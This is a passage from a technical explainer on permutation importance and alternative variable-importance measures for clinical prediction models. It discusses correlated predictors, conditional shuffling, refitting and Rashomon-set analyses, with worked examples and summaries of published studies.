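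Shuffling X₁ gives each patient another patient's value, so X₁ and X₂ no longer cancel. A patient with a value of 1 who receives −1 gets a prediction of −2. The prediction is now the difference between two independent quantities with variance 1, so its variance is 2. Since the prediction is also unrelated to Y, the expected squared error is 1 + 2 = 3. The importance of X₁ is 2 as a difference and 3 as a ratio. The short formula from the previous section gives the same difference, 2 × b₁ × Cov(X₁, Y + X₂) = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

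Training can produce a model that relies on the difference between two nearly identical predictors, even though nobody would design one that way. Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 observations with five predictors and trained a linear model with interactions on 70% of them. Two of the predictors were unrelated to the outcome, and one was a copy of the other with a tiny error added. The model fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 on test data, but it included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. On real observations, this term changes a typical prediction by less than 0.001. Shuffling one of the two predictors breaks the match between them, and the term then adds 2 × 0.36² ≈ 0.26 to the squared error, about 25 times the model's original error of 0.0103. Permutation importance therefore marked both useless predictors as relevant. Hospital data can easily contain such pairs, for example when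 the same blood test is stored in two units with slightly different rounding.

Even when predictors are independent, a non-zero score doesn't guarantee that a predictor is associated with the outcome on its own. In another of Ewald and colleagues' examples, two predictors are independent coin flips, and the outcome occurs when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR rule). A medical version might be a complication that occurs whenever a donor and recipient differ on a blood marker that half of all people carry. Neither person's marker alone predicts the risk, but the two together predict it perfectly. Shuffling either one makes half the predictions wrong, so the squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. The model does need both markers, so this score is not an artefact, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that carriers have more complications.

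Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero score implies an association with the outcome if the predictor is independent of the others among patients with the same outcome. The donor example fails this condition because, among patients with the complication, knowing the donor's marker reveals the recipient's. Few clinical datasets would meet it, because age, creatinine and blood pressure would have to be unrelated among the patients who died and also among those who survived.

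A score of zero also doesn't prove that there is no association. The first section gave the example of a predictor that affects only how widely outcomes scatter. Ewald and colleagues show that this problem affects every method that replaces one predictor's values and measures the loss, including the conditional version that keeps shuffled patients realistic. Zero does rule out an association if the model is the best possible under cross-entropy, a loss that scores the whole predicted distribution, and the predictor is independent of the others, both overall and among patients with the same outcome.

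### The reply from the model's side

A defender can accept all these results and answer that the score is meant to describe the model, not the disease. The model x₁ − x₂ does use x₁, and shuffling that column would ruin its predictions. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, describe such methods as "true to the model but not true to the data". One benefit is that a predictor the model never uses always scores zero, however closely it is correlated with one the model does use. Some alternatives that account for the correlations, including a conditional form of SHAP, can give such a predictor a nonzero score.

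Molnar and colleagues add that extrapolation can be the right choice when the question is how a model responds outside its usual data. The mislabelled blood samples in the previous section are an example, because swapping two patients' results creates the same kind of mismatched combinations as a shuffle. But extrapolation can mislead in a chart meant to show how the model treats ordinary patients, because much of a score can come from combinations that the hospital will never see.

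Hooker and colleagues recognise this distinction. They call the description of one fixed model a "model audit" and direct their criticism at people who use the score to learn about the underlying relationship. They also argue that shuffling misleads badly only when the predictors are correlated and the learning method is flexible. With their linear models, the predictors were still ranked in the right order of importance at a correlation of 0.9.

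The second limit is too generous to linear models, as Ewald and colleagues' near-copies show. The importance formula squares the estimated coefficient, which turns random error in either direction into extra importance. On average, the score comes out as

2 × (true coefficient² + standard error²) × Var(X)

In Hooker and colleagues' simulation, the standard error for x₁ was only about 0.02 even at the high correlation, because there were 2,000 observations and very little noise. That is negligible compared with the true coefficient of 1. In Ewald and colleagues' data, the copies were so similar that the standard error was about 1.2, so a useless predictor could easily get a coefficient of 0.36 by chance. A clinical logistic regression with a few hundred patients and several overlapping blood tests could have the same problem. Wide confidence intervals around the coefficients of correlated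 predictors are a warning sign that analysts can check without any new method.

### A test for extrapolation

Molnar and colleagues warn that a table of correlations can miss non-linear dependence between predictors, and they recommend adding at least one measure that can detect it. For example, models often represent the hour of admission by its sine and cosine, so that 11 p.m. is close to midnight. Over a full day the two numbers have no correlation, yet each nearly determines the other, and shuffling one produces pairs of values that don't correspond to any time of day.

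*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) instead measures the extrapolation. Its test, which is for random forests, adds a column of random numbers to the data before training, as a baseline certain to be independent of everything else. After shuffling a predictor, it finds the leaf that each patient reaches in every tree and calculates the average distance between that patient and the training patients in the same leaf. If the predictor is independent of the others, shuffling it should increase this distance no more than shuffling the baseline does. The test compares the two distances for each patient and gives a small p-value when the gap is larger than chance would explain.

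Foote and Krizanc tried the test on simulated data with 500 observations and eight predictors, all with a coefficient of 1. When two of the predictors had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave them p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median for each independent predictor was well above 0.5. The test also worked when the two predictors were the sine and cosine of a random angle. In another version, six of the eight predictors formed two correlated groups of three, and the test flagged all six. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent predictors last, although all eight should have tied under its own definition. This is the bias that Hooker and colleagues described.

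At a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8 and the scores were only slightly inflated. Foote and Krizanc advise against a fixed threshold of 0.05 because a smaller distortion could still change the order of closely ranked predictors.

The test becomes less useful as the number of predictors grows, because in many dimensions all patients are far apart and the distances stop being informative. Foote and Krizanc saw this with as few as 250 predictors, in samples of up to 150. Before testing a prostate cancer dataset, they reduced its 630 genes to seven combined scores. Three of the seven showed signs of extrapolation, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test patients.

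Their check on the test is flawed because they treat conditional permutation importance as the truth and take the amount by which the ordinary score exceeds it as a sign of extrapolation. The two measures differ even when the model makes no prediction errors anywhere. For example, with a coefficient of 1, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.75, the ordinary importance is 2 and the conditional importance is 0.875. A low p-value is good evidence that the shuffled patients are unlike the training patients, but the test doesn't measure how much this distorts the score.

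### Keeping shuffled patients realistic

A more ambitious response is to change the shuffle so that it stops producing impossible patients. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to do this. Cynthia Rudin, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the defence of model reliance with Fisher and Dominici.

The first method builds on an idea from that earlier paper. To shuffle weight, the analyst predicts each patient's weight from their other measurements and shuffles only the remainder. A patient 5 kg heavier than predicted might pass those 5 kg to another patient, whose new weight would still roughly fit their own waist measurement. This still produces some values outside the possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore first convert every predictor to a bell-shaped scale according to its rank, shuffle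 the remainders on that scale, and convert back, which keeps every value between the lowest and highest in the data.

The second method uses the same scale but replaces the values with knockoffs. These are artificial copies that have the same relationships with the other predictors as the original values but add no information about the outcome.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-predictor simulation with both methods. At a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ in the random forests but not in the neural networks, contrary to the 2019 result. A likely reason is that these networks had learned the straight-line formula almost exactly, and a model that has found the right formula can extrapolate safely. The networks' squared error on new data was about 0.01, equal to the variance of the noise, while the forests' was 0.12.

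With restricted shuffling, the linear models and networks came close to the correct values, and the forests varied more. But the correct value for x₁ was now 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the predictors were independent. The restricted score counts only what a predictor adds to the others, so it partly measures something different from the unrestricted score.

The most dramatic result comes from a standard dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, in which models predict house prices from 13 predictors. The best model was a linear regression with a term for every pair of predictors. Under ordinary shuffling, its most important predictor was the share of land zoned for large plots, which scored about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so shuffling that column made the model far worse than predicting the average price everywhere. Restricting the shuffling in the first way cut the score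 to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the leading predictors. The choice of repair mattered a great deal, however, because the score was still 54 with knockoffs.

SHAP had the same problem with this model. For one area with a price of $8,800 and a predicted price of $6,000, it attributed $448,000 to property tax. The calculation had used the model's predictions for impossible combinations of predictor values, including a predicted price of about minus a million dollars.

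The studies disagree about which models suffer most.

| Study | Linear model | Neural network | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hooker and colleagues, ten predictors | correct order | overrated the pair | overrated the pair |
| Borgonovo and colleagues, ten predictors | little inflation | little inflation | overrated the pair |
| Ewald and colleagues, near-copies | credited two useless predictors | not tested | largely unaffected |
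| Borgonovo and colleagues, Boston | 220 against 0.72 for one predictor | about four times too high for one predictor | least affected |

Differences in how the models extrapolate can explain much of the disagreement. A forest averages outcomes in its training data, so its predictions can be wrong but can't fall outside the range of those outcomes. A regression with products of predictors has no such limit. The Boston model was very flexible despite being called linear, because it had 92 coefficients to estimate from about 405 neighbourhoods. A model's label is therefore a poor guide to the risk of implausible predictions. It is more informative to plot the predictions before and after shuffling, as Borgonovo and colleagues do, and look for values that no patient could have.

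Their guarantee that the shuffled data follow the original distribution also depends on a Gaussian copula describing how the predictors are related, meaning that they follow a joint bell curve after the change of scale. This may be a fair approximation for weight and waist circumference. It doesn't suit sex and pregnancy, because a joint bell curve gives every combination of two yes-or-no values some probability unless the correlation behind them is perfect, so the shuffled data would still occasionally record a man as pregnant. For that pair, the analyst can shuffle pregnancy among the women without using a copula.

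## What conditional shuffling, refitting and grouping measure instead

The restricted shuffles of Borgonovo and colleagues kept patients realistic but changed what the score measured. Ewald and colleagues argue that different importance measures suit different questions, so analysts should settle their question before choosing a measure. They cite a study in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mostly for superficial reasons, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their expectations.

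Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers in patients with and without a disease. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease at all, whether the best possible prediction requires it when all the other measurements are available, or whether a chosen set of other biomarkers could replace it. According to their paper, no importance score can be used to answer more than one of these questions at a time.

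The answers can differ in either direction. A noisy copy of a useful biomarker is associated with the disease but adds no information beyond the original. The donor's blood marker in the previous section had no association with the complication on its own, but prediction was impossible without it.

### Two kidney markers

Creatinine, a waste product from muscle, and cystatin C, a small protein, both build up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. Suppose a model uses them to predict the blood level of a drug that the kidneys remove. The liver removes a little of the drug too, so the model also uses a liver test. In this constructed example, the true relationship is

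drug level = creatinine + cystatin C + 0.5 × liver test + noise

The three predictors and the noise each have a variance of 1. The kidney markers have a correlation of 0.98, and the liver test is unrelated to both. The model has learned the formula exactly, so its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise. It also extrapolates perfectly, so any disagreement between the measures below comes from their definitions.

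| Measure | Creatinine | Cystatin C | Liver test | Both kidney markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used alone | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0.25 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary shuffling | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 7.92 |
| Conditional shuffling | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 7.92 |
| Refitting without it | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 3.96 |

The top row gives the fall in squared error compared with predicting the average drug level for everyone. The other rows give the rise in squared error compared with the full model.

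Creatinine is associated with the drug level and accounts for 75% of its variation on its own, but it adds almost nothing to the other two predictors. Whether other predictors can replace it depends on which ones are used. Adding creatinine to cystatin C lowers the error by only 0.04, but adding it to the liver test lowers the error by 3.92.

To find out whether a predictor is associated with the outcome on its own, Ewald and colleagues suggest training a model on that predictor alone, as in the top row, or running an ordinary statistical test of association. Permutation importance is a poor substitute for either method. In their simulation with five predictors, it missed one that was associated with the outcome, presumably because the model relied on a close copy of that predictor instead.

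### Shuffling among similar patients

Conditional permutation importance measures what a predictor adds to the others. In the example, it shuffles creatinine only among patients with the same cystatin C and liver results. These patients have nearly the same creatinine, so the shuffling barely changes the predictions. For a linear model that has learned the true formula, the score is twice the squared coefficient times the part of the predictor's variance that the other predictors can't account for. Here the score is 2 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.08.

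Strobl and colleagues introduced the method for random forests in 2008. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) describes its steps. The algorithm first finds the predictors that are highly correlated with the one of interest. It then sorts patients into bins, using the cut points at which each tree has already split those correlated predictors. Finally, it shuffles the predictor of interest within each bin and measures the loss of accuracy. Every bin needs enough patients to shuffle, so with many correlated predictors the bins have to be wide, and patients can again receive implausible values.

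Fisher and colleagues point out that this version works only for tree models and that Strobl and colleagues did not define exactly what it estimates. Fisher and colleagues instead define conditional model reliance as the expected loss when patients swap values of a predictor only with others who match them on every other predictor, divided by the original loss. For creatinine it is 1.08, compared with an ordinary model reliance of 3. They propose three ways to estimate conditional reliance.

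Weighting uses every pair of patients but weights each new combination of values by the probability of the swapped value given the patient's other values, divided by the swapped value's overall probability. In Hooker and colleagues' pregnancy example, 8% of the women and 4% of all patients are pregnant, so a positive pregnancy value has a weight of 0.08 / 0.04 = 2 when given to a woman and 0 when given to a man. Impossible combinations therefore don't affect the average. The analyst has to know these probabilities, which are easy to calculate from patient counts for two yes-or-no predictors but very hard to estimate for twenty blood tests.

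Matching uses only pairs of patients who agree exactly on the other predictors, so it doesn't require the probability of each swapped value. It does need to correct for the size of each group of matching patients, because large groups form a disproportionate number of pairs. If 90% of patients are of one type and 10% of another, only about 1% of the matched pairs come from the smaller group. Dividing each pair's loss by the group's share of patients weights each group in proportion to its size. The main difficulty is finding matches. Ten yes-or-no predictors have 1,024 possible combinations, so even the 1,766 men in Teshale and colleagues' test data would average fewer than two per combination.

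For continuous measurements, Fisher and colleagues suggest swapping only the residuals, the differences between real and predicted values. Borgonovo and colleagues later adapted this idea. Swapping residuals requires them to be unrelated to the other predictors. If creatinine varies more among patients with failing kidneys, a healthy patient could receive a residual that only a very ill one would have.

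Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, turned residual swapping into a statistical test:

1. Train the main model, in their case a deep neural network.
2. For each predictor, train a random forest to predict it from all the others.
3. Subtract the forest's predictions from the real values to get the residuals.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the test patients and add them back to the predictions.
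5. Run the main model on the altered values and record the change in each patient's loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, average the changes, and divide by their estimated standard deviation to get a p-value.

They prove that this test controls false positives in large samples if the learning method is good enough. Ordinary shuffling has no such guarantee. For a linear model, they show that the score of a useless but correlated predictor generally doesn't shrink to zero as the number of test patients grows, because the small errors in the trained model's coefficients stay fixed.

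Their first simulation had 300 observations and 100 predictors in ten blocks, with only five predictors affecting the outcome. As they raised the correlation within blocks from 0 to 0.8, the conditional test kept false positives at the intended 5%, while the ordinary test increasingly exceeded that rate. Yet the two methods ranked the five real predictors above the rest almost equally well, so the conditional test's advantage in this simulation was in deciding which scores to treat as real.

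Chamma and colleagues also analysed brain scans and social characteristics of 8,357 volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. When the model predicted age, ordinary shuffling marked 66 brain measurements as important, but 16 of them failed the conditional test. The researchers attribute the difference to spurious findings caused by correlation. The data cannot establish this because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, nobody knows which measurements truly matter. A brain measurement with a near-duplicate could fail the conditional test even if it carries a lot of information about age.

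The method needs one extra model per predictor, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of predictors. Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero conditional score means the predictor adds information beyond the others, even if the main model is poor. This holds for exact conditional shuffling, so in practice it depends on how well the extra models capture the relationships between predictors. A score of zero is weaker evidence that the predictor adds nothing, because the main model may have failed to learn from it.

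### Training the model again

To measure refitting importance, the analyst deletes a column, trains a new model with the same method and settings, and compares its loss with the original model's on held-out patients. Because no values are shuffled, all the patients are real and neither model has to extrapolate to artificial ones.

When the model is refitted without creatinine, the coefficient of cystatin C nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.98, so the loss rises only from 1 to 1.04. This increase is half the conditional score, just as filling in an average raises the loss half as much as ordinary shuffling. Refitting and conditional shuffling therefore rank predictors in the same order in a linear model with the best-fitting coefficients.

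An analyst who deleted both kidney markers because each scored 0.04 would raise the loss from 1 to 4.96. Deleting one marker at a time and recalculating the scores avoids this mistake, because once creatinine is gone, the refitting score of cystatin C rises from 0.04 to 3.92.

Refitting also has stricter requirements. Ewald and colleagues show that if both the full and the reduced model are the best possible, a non-zero score proves that the predictor adds information. They acknowledge that nobody can be certain of having such models in practice. A difference in loss may come from one training run going better than the other. A hospital that has bought a fixed risk score can't use the method unless it can retrain the score.

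Refitting can be impractical for large models because every predictor requires a full training run. Chamma and colleagues replace each of these runs with a small random forest. In their simulations with 1,000 observations and strongly correlated predictors, refitting controlled false positives but often missed predictors that mattered. Conditional shuffling did much better with a neural network as the main model but had the same weakness with a random forest, so the choice of learning method may explain part of the difference.

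### Shuffling related predictors as a block

Grouped permutation can show that a model needs at least one of the kidney markers, which conditional shuffling and refitting cannot show when applied to one predictor at a time. It gives each patient both the creatinine and cystatin C values from the same other patient, so the two markers still agree with each other but no longer match the patient's drug level. The loss rises by 7.92, far more than for any single predictor.

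The individual scores do not add up to this result. With ordinary shuffling they sum to 2 + 2 = 4, because each is measured while the other marker is still correct. When both markers are wrong in the same direction, their errors add up before squaring. The conditional scores sum to only 0.16. Plagwitz, Brenner and colleagues, in *Supporting AI-Explainability by Analyzing Feature Subsets in a Machine Learning Model*, also advise against summing, since each score assumes that the model still has every other predictor.

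Plagwitz and colleagues have experts define the groups, and their algorithm shuffles one group at a time in the test data. It repeats this over several splits of the data into training and test sets and averages the results. To compare different outcomes, they divide the drop in performance by the performance before shuffling.

They applied the method to brain scans of 403 people, with measurements grouped by brain region. Separate models predicted whether a person was over 50, what sex they were, and whether they had signs of dementia. The cerebral cortex was the most important region for predicting age and dementia, and white matter was the most important for sex. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory, contributed to predicting dementia but not age or sex. It may still be related to age, because the model could have obtained the same information from the cortex, and grouping only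 accounts for duplicate information within a group.

Shuffling features as a group can also still make the model extrapolate. If the liver test were correlated with the kidney markers, shuffling the markers together would still produce patients with unusual combinations of values. An analyst can avoid this by shuffling the group conditionally, or by retraining the model without the group, as Teshale and colleagues did with their social factors.

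Grouped permutation takes little computation, because it reuses one trained model and there are fewer groups than predictors. But the analyst has to choose the groups, preferably before seeing any scores, and the result doesn't show which members of a group to keep. Combining it with refitting is more useful for the kidney markers, because it shows that the model needs one of them and that either is enough.

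### Whether conditional scores are too low

Zhu and Apley object that conditional measures understate the importance of correlated predictors. They consider a linear model with the same structure as the kidney example. A closely related conditional measure gives each correlated predictor an importance of

b² × (1 − ρ²)

where b is its coefficient and ρ is the correlation. As the correlation approaches 1, the importance approaches zero, however large the coefficient. In the kidney example, the liver test comes out ahead of both markers even though its coefficient is half as large. Zhu and Apley regard this as just as serious a problem as extrapolation.

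In their view, the importance of a predictor in a linear model should depend only on its own coefficient and variance. A conditional score also depends on how the predictors are correlated in the current patients, and those correlations may change. If a new drug raised creatinine without affecting cystatin C, the model's predictions would shift by creatinine's full coefficient multiplied by the rise.

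Their alternative uses accumulated local effects. The analyst sorts patients into narrow intervals by creatinine. For each patient, the model makes one prediction with creatinine at the bottom of the interval and one with it at the top, leaving everything else unchanged. Because the intervals are narrow, the altered records stay close to real patients. The analyst averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. This gives a curve, and the variance of the curve is the importance. A more elaborate version also captures interactions by following many separate paths through the data. In the kidney example, this measure gives 1 for each kidney marker and 0.25 for the liver test, whatever the correlation.

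But conditional scores measure something different. Chamma and colleagues want to know whether a measurement is worth acquiring on top of the others. If a clinic already measures cystatin C, creatinine adds very little, so a score near zero is correct. That score is an underestimate only if the target is the coefficient. Zhu and Apley choose that target openly. They say they aim to interpret a given model's predictions, and they accept that some of the properties they want are debatable. Their objection does apply to a paper that presents conditional scores as a list of what the model responds to most.

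Like SHAP, their measure doesn't use the patients' outcomes, so it would give age a positive score in the four-patient example. It also depends on how training happened to divide the weight between near-duplicates. A model that used 2 × creatinine and ignored cystatin C would have a loss of 1.04, almost the same as before, but the scores would change from 1 and 1 to 4 and 0.

### What a score of zero means

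*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts importance measures by what it means for a predictor to have no importance. It compares this to a null hypothesis, which specifies what the absence of an effect means before anyone tests for it. The table applies the paper's definitions to creatinine, assuming for simplicity that cystatin C is an exact copy of it.

| Kind of irrelevance | Definition | Creatinine |
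| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | changing the predictor never changes the model's prediction | relevant |
| Statistical, on its own | the predictor is independent of the outcome | relevant |
| Statistical, given the others | the predictor adds no information to the others | irrelevant |
| Predictive | the best model of a given kind does equally well without it | irrelevant |
| Causal | changing the predictor would not change the outcome | irrelevant if it only reflects kidney function |

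The variables that add no information beyond the others are often, but not always, the ones a model can predict equally well without. Suppose both low and high potassium are dangerous, and a dataset contains potassium and the square of its distance from normal. The squared column adds no information, because potassium determines it. Conditional shuffling gives it a score of zero, since patients with the same potassium have the same square. But a linear model retrained without that column can't reproduce the U-shaped risk, so refitting gives it a high score. Raskutti and colleagues use an example of this form to show that refitting depends on the kind of model as well as on the data.

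Raskutti and colleagues also compared methods on real data from 461 tumour samples with 300 molecular measurements. The measurements overlapped heavily, and a typical one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match. MinSHAP, one of the methods, scores each predictor by its smallest contribution across different sets of the others. It gave all 300 measurements a score of zero, although a random forest using the same measurements distinguished the two tumour types with an AUROC of 0.77. They note that predictors can be irrelevant individually but necessary as a group, and leave a framework for groups to future work.

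Permutation importance has no clear place in their scheme. Their table of 14 methods lists refitting as a measure of predictive irrelevance but omits permutation importance. They mention both as related measures when they define predictive irrelevance. But in their simulations, they class permutation importance with methods that test how sensitive a fixed model is to each predictor, which would make it a measure of functional irrelevance.

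The simulation results favour the functional reading. Each dataset had 18 predictors, 12 of which were pure noise. In one dataset, the other six formed three pairs of near-copies, and the true formula used both members of every pair. Permutation importance gave the copies high scores, as did two methods that examine only a model's predictions. Refitting scored all six so low that, with 500 observations, they were hard to distinguish from the noise. Raskutti and colleagues calculated permutation importance with the true formula in place of a trained model, so the permutation scores contain no extrapolation errors.

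Even as a functional measure, permutation importance cannot show that a predictor is unused. An unused predictor always scores zero, but so can one that the model uses, like age in the four-patient example. A high score isn't evidence of predictive relevance either, since creatinine scores 2.00 under ordinary shuffling in a model that could do almost as well without it.

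## Whether equally accurate models agree on what matters

Models trained on the same patients often rank the predictors differently. In *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, a study of blood clots in hospital patients, a central line (a tube in a large vein) ranked first in the logistic regression and gradient boosting models but outside the top ten in the random forest. This may be because the researchers did not measure importance the same way in every model. *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries* used SHAP for the same three kinds of model, so a difference in method can't explain its disagreements. The rankings were strongly correlated overall, but low nutrition and moisture were highly important only in the logistic regression, and smoking had more weight in the other two models.

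Some of the disagreement between equally accurate models is sampling error, which data from more patients would reduce, but some would remain even with unlimited data. If two models predict equally well but rely on different measurements, it is unclear whether a measurement's importance is a property of the prediction problem or only of each fitted model.

### Two identical predictors

The simplest case has two columns, X₁ and X₂, that contain the same blood test. Each has a variance of 1, and the outcome is Y = X₁ + noise. Consider the model

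prediction = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

Because the columns are identical, the prediction for every real patient is X₁, whatever the value of a. The squared error is always the variance of the noise, so no amount of data could help us choose between values of a.

Shuffling the first column gives each patient another patient's value, X₁′. The prediction becomes aX₁′ + (1 − a)X₁, and the error becomes noise + a(X₁ − X₁′). The difference between two independent values with variance 1 has a variance of 2, so the squared error rises by 2a², which is the importance of x₁. By the same argument, the importance of x₂ is 2(1 − a)².

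| a | Model | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2x₁ − x₂ | 8 | 2 |

Every score in the table is correct for its own model. The value of a depends on how the developer trained the model. The lasso would typically keep one column and drop the other, while a method that penalises the squares of the coefficients would split the weight equally between them.

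In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) derive a general formula for linear models that gives the same result. They recommend plotting the scores of all the good models together, with one axis per predictor. The cloud of points can show that one predictor is important only when another is not, which separate charts would not show.

*Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* cites a comparison of five gene-expression models for breast cancer. Four of them agreed significantly on patients' prognosis, even though they used very different inputs.

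### The range of importance among good models

Exact duplicates of variables are rare in hospital data, but near-duplicates are common. With near-duplicates and unlimited data, one linear model would be slightly better than all the others, but some could be so close that a hospital would have no practical reason to prefer the best one.

Fisher and colleagues call the collection of such models a Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. The analyst chooses a kind of model, a reference model and a margin ε. The Rashomon set is then every model f of that kind for which

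expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε

The reference could be a flowchart that an emergency department already uses. Model class reliance is the range from a predictor's lowest to its highest permutation importance among the models in this set.

In the kidney example from the previous section, the best linear model has a squared error of 1. Suppose the analyst accepts any linear model with an error of up to 1.05. An error of 1.05 would lower the share of variation the model accounts for only from 81% to 80%. The ranges of importance, measured as differences in loss, are as follows.

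| Shuffled | Best model | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creatinine | 2.00 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Cystatin C | 2.00 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Liver test | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Both kidney markers as a block | 7.92 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

The model with the highest score for creatinine uses 2.12 × creatinine − 0.12 × cystatin C. The set also includes a model that ignores creatinine.

Fisher and colleagues draw a conclusion from each end of the range. If the maximum is low, no good model of that kind relies much on the predictor, so dropping it reduces accuracy only slightly. This applies to one predictor at a time, because twenty unrelated predictors could each have a low maximum and together carry most of the information. If the minimum is high, every good model has to rely on the predictor. The block of kidney markers has a high minimum, so accurate linear prediction of the drug level requires at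 least one of them.

A wide range like creatinine's shows that one good model can do without creatinine while another may depend on it heavily, so it supports neither conclusion. Readers can't see this in a paper that reports only the best model's score of 2.00 or only a refitting importance of 0.04.

How closely one model's ranking of predictors matches the rankings from other good models depends on the dataset. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the best decision tree with rankings from the 10,000 best, measuring importance by removing each predictor in turn. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the best tree alone, τ was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking one. Using the best 100 trees instead raised it to 0.89 and 0.64, so a modest number of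 good models may reveal most of the disagreement.

Some clinical researchers now examine variable importance across several models. *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* used ShapleyVIC, which combines SHAP-type scores from many nearly optimal models, on data from 4,494 cardiac arrest patients. Thirteen of the 20 predictors had importance scores with 95% intervals entirely above zero. Gender had the eleventh highest score, but its interval included zero. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* used a simpler check, comparing SHAP rankings across the three best tree-based models. All three use gradient boosting, however, so agreement between them would be weak evidence about other kinds of model.

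Even the full range applies only to the measured predictors and the chosen kind of model. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) show this with data on loan defaults in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. When the percentage of accounts with a balance was the only predictor, its importance was clearly above zero in all the good models. After they added other predictors, its range included zero. They propose widening the Rashomon set enough to allow for unmeasured variables. How much to widen it depends on those missing variables, which the data can't settle, so the analyst has to decide.

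### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

A range also doesn't show whether most good models are near its top or bottom, and its ends can move a lot when the data change slightly. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (*The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, 2023) resampled a dataset of 124 observations 500 times. The number of good models varied from ten to over ten thousand across the resamples. In one resample, a predictor's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the predictor essential to every good model.

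Their alternative is a distribution of importance over both models and resamples:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original patients, with repeats.
2. Find every good model for that dataset.
3. Calculate the predictor's importance in each of these models.
4. For each value k, record the fraction of the good models with an importance of k or less.
5. Repeat for many resampled datasets and average the fractions.

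The result, plotted against k, gives a median and an interval for each predictor. Each resample has equal weight, so one with ten thousand good models counts no more than one with ten. The method works with permutation importance or other measures. Donnelly and colleagues used it to look for genes linked to the amount of HIV in patients' cells, and it highlighted one, LINC00486, that researchers had not previously studied in connection with the virus.

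But these fractions are not probabilities that a predictor matters, and they depend on how many models of each type the analyst's chosen class contains. In the duplicate example, suppose the class includes every way of dividing the weight between the two columns, all counted equally. The average importance of x₁ is then 2/3. If the hospital stored the same test in a third column, the average would fall to 1/3, although the patients had not changed.

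To connect the distribution to the data-generating process, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with nearly the same loss as the true process also have nearly the same variable importance. They argue that this is realistic for several kinds of model, including linear ones. The assumption fails for duplicate columns, where every model has the same loss but the importance of x₁ can be anything from 0 upwards.

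### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such predictors can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one predictor a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of predictors in order, with no ties.

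The proof requires only two good models in which two predictors have opposite orders of importance. In the duplicate example, x₁ has an importance of 0.18 and x₂ has 0.98 in the model with a = 0.3, and these scores are reversed in the model with a = 0.7. A complete ranking must put one predictor above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. Putting x₁ first is not faithful to the model with a = 0.3, where x₂ has the higher score. Putting x₂ first is likewise not faithful to the model with a = 0.7.

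The argument applies to any importance score, including permutation importance, but it assumes that the two opposing models exist. Caraker and colleagues show that they do when two predictors are interchangeable in the population. If a model scores these predictors differently, swapping the roles of their columns produces a new model with the same expected loss and the two scores exchanged.

Models can consistently rank two highly correlated features when one is clearly more important than the other. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient boosting models on measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumour samples and compared their SHAP rankings. The largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Average area and average concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%,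 because their importance clearly differed.

These flip rates reflect differences between test patients as well as between models, because each model had its own test set. With 50 models and the same test patients for each, 102 of the 435 pairs had a flip rate above 10%, down from 162.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if any two predictors with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in at least three of the 20 models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 predictors and 93% of the rest. In a targeted survey of nine health care datasets, six were unstable.

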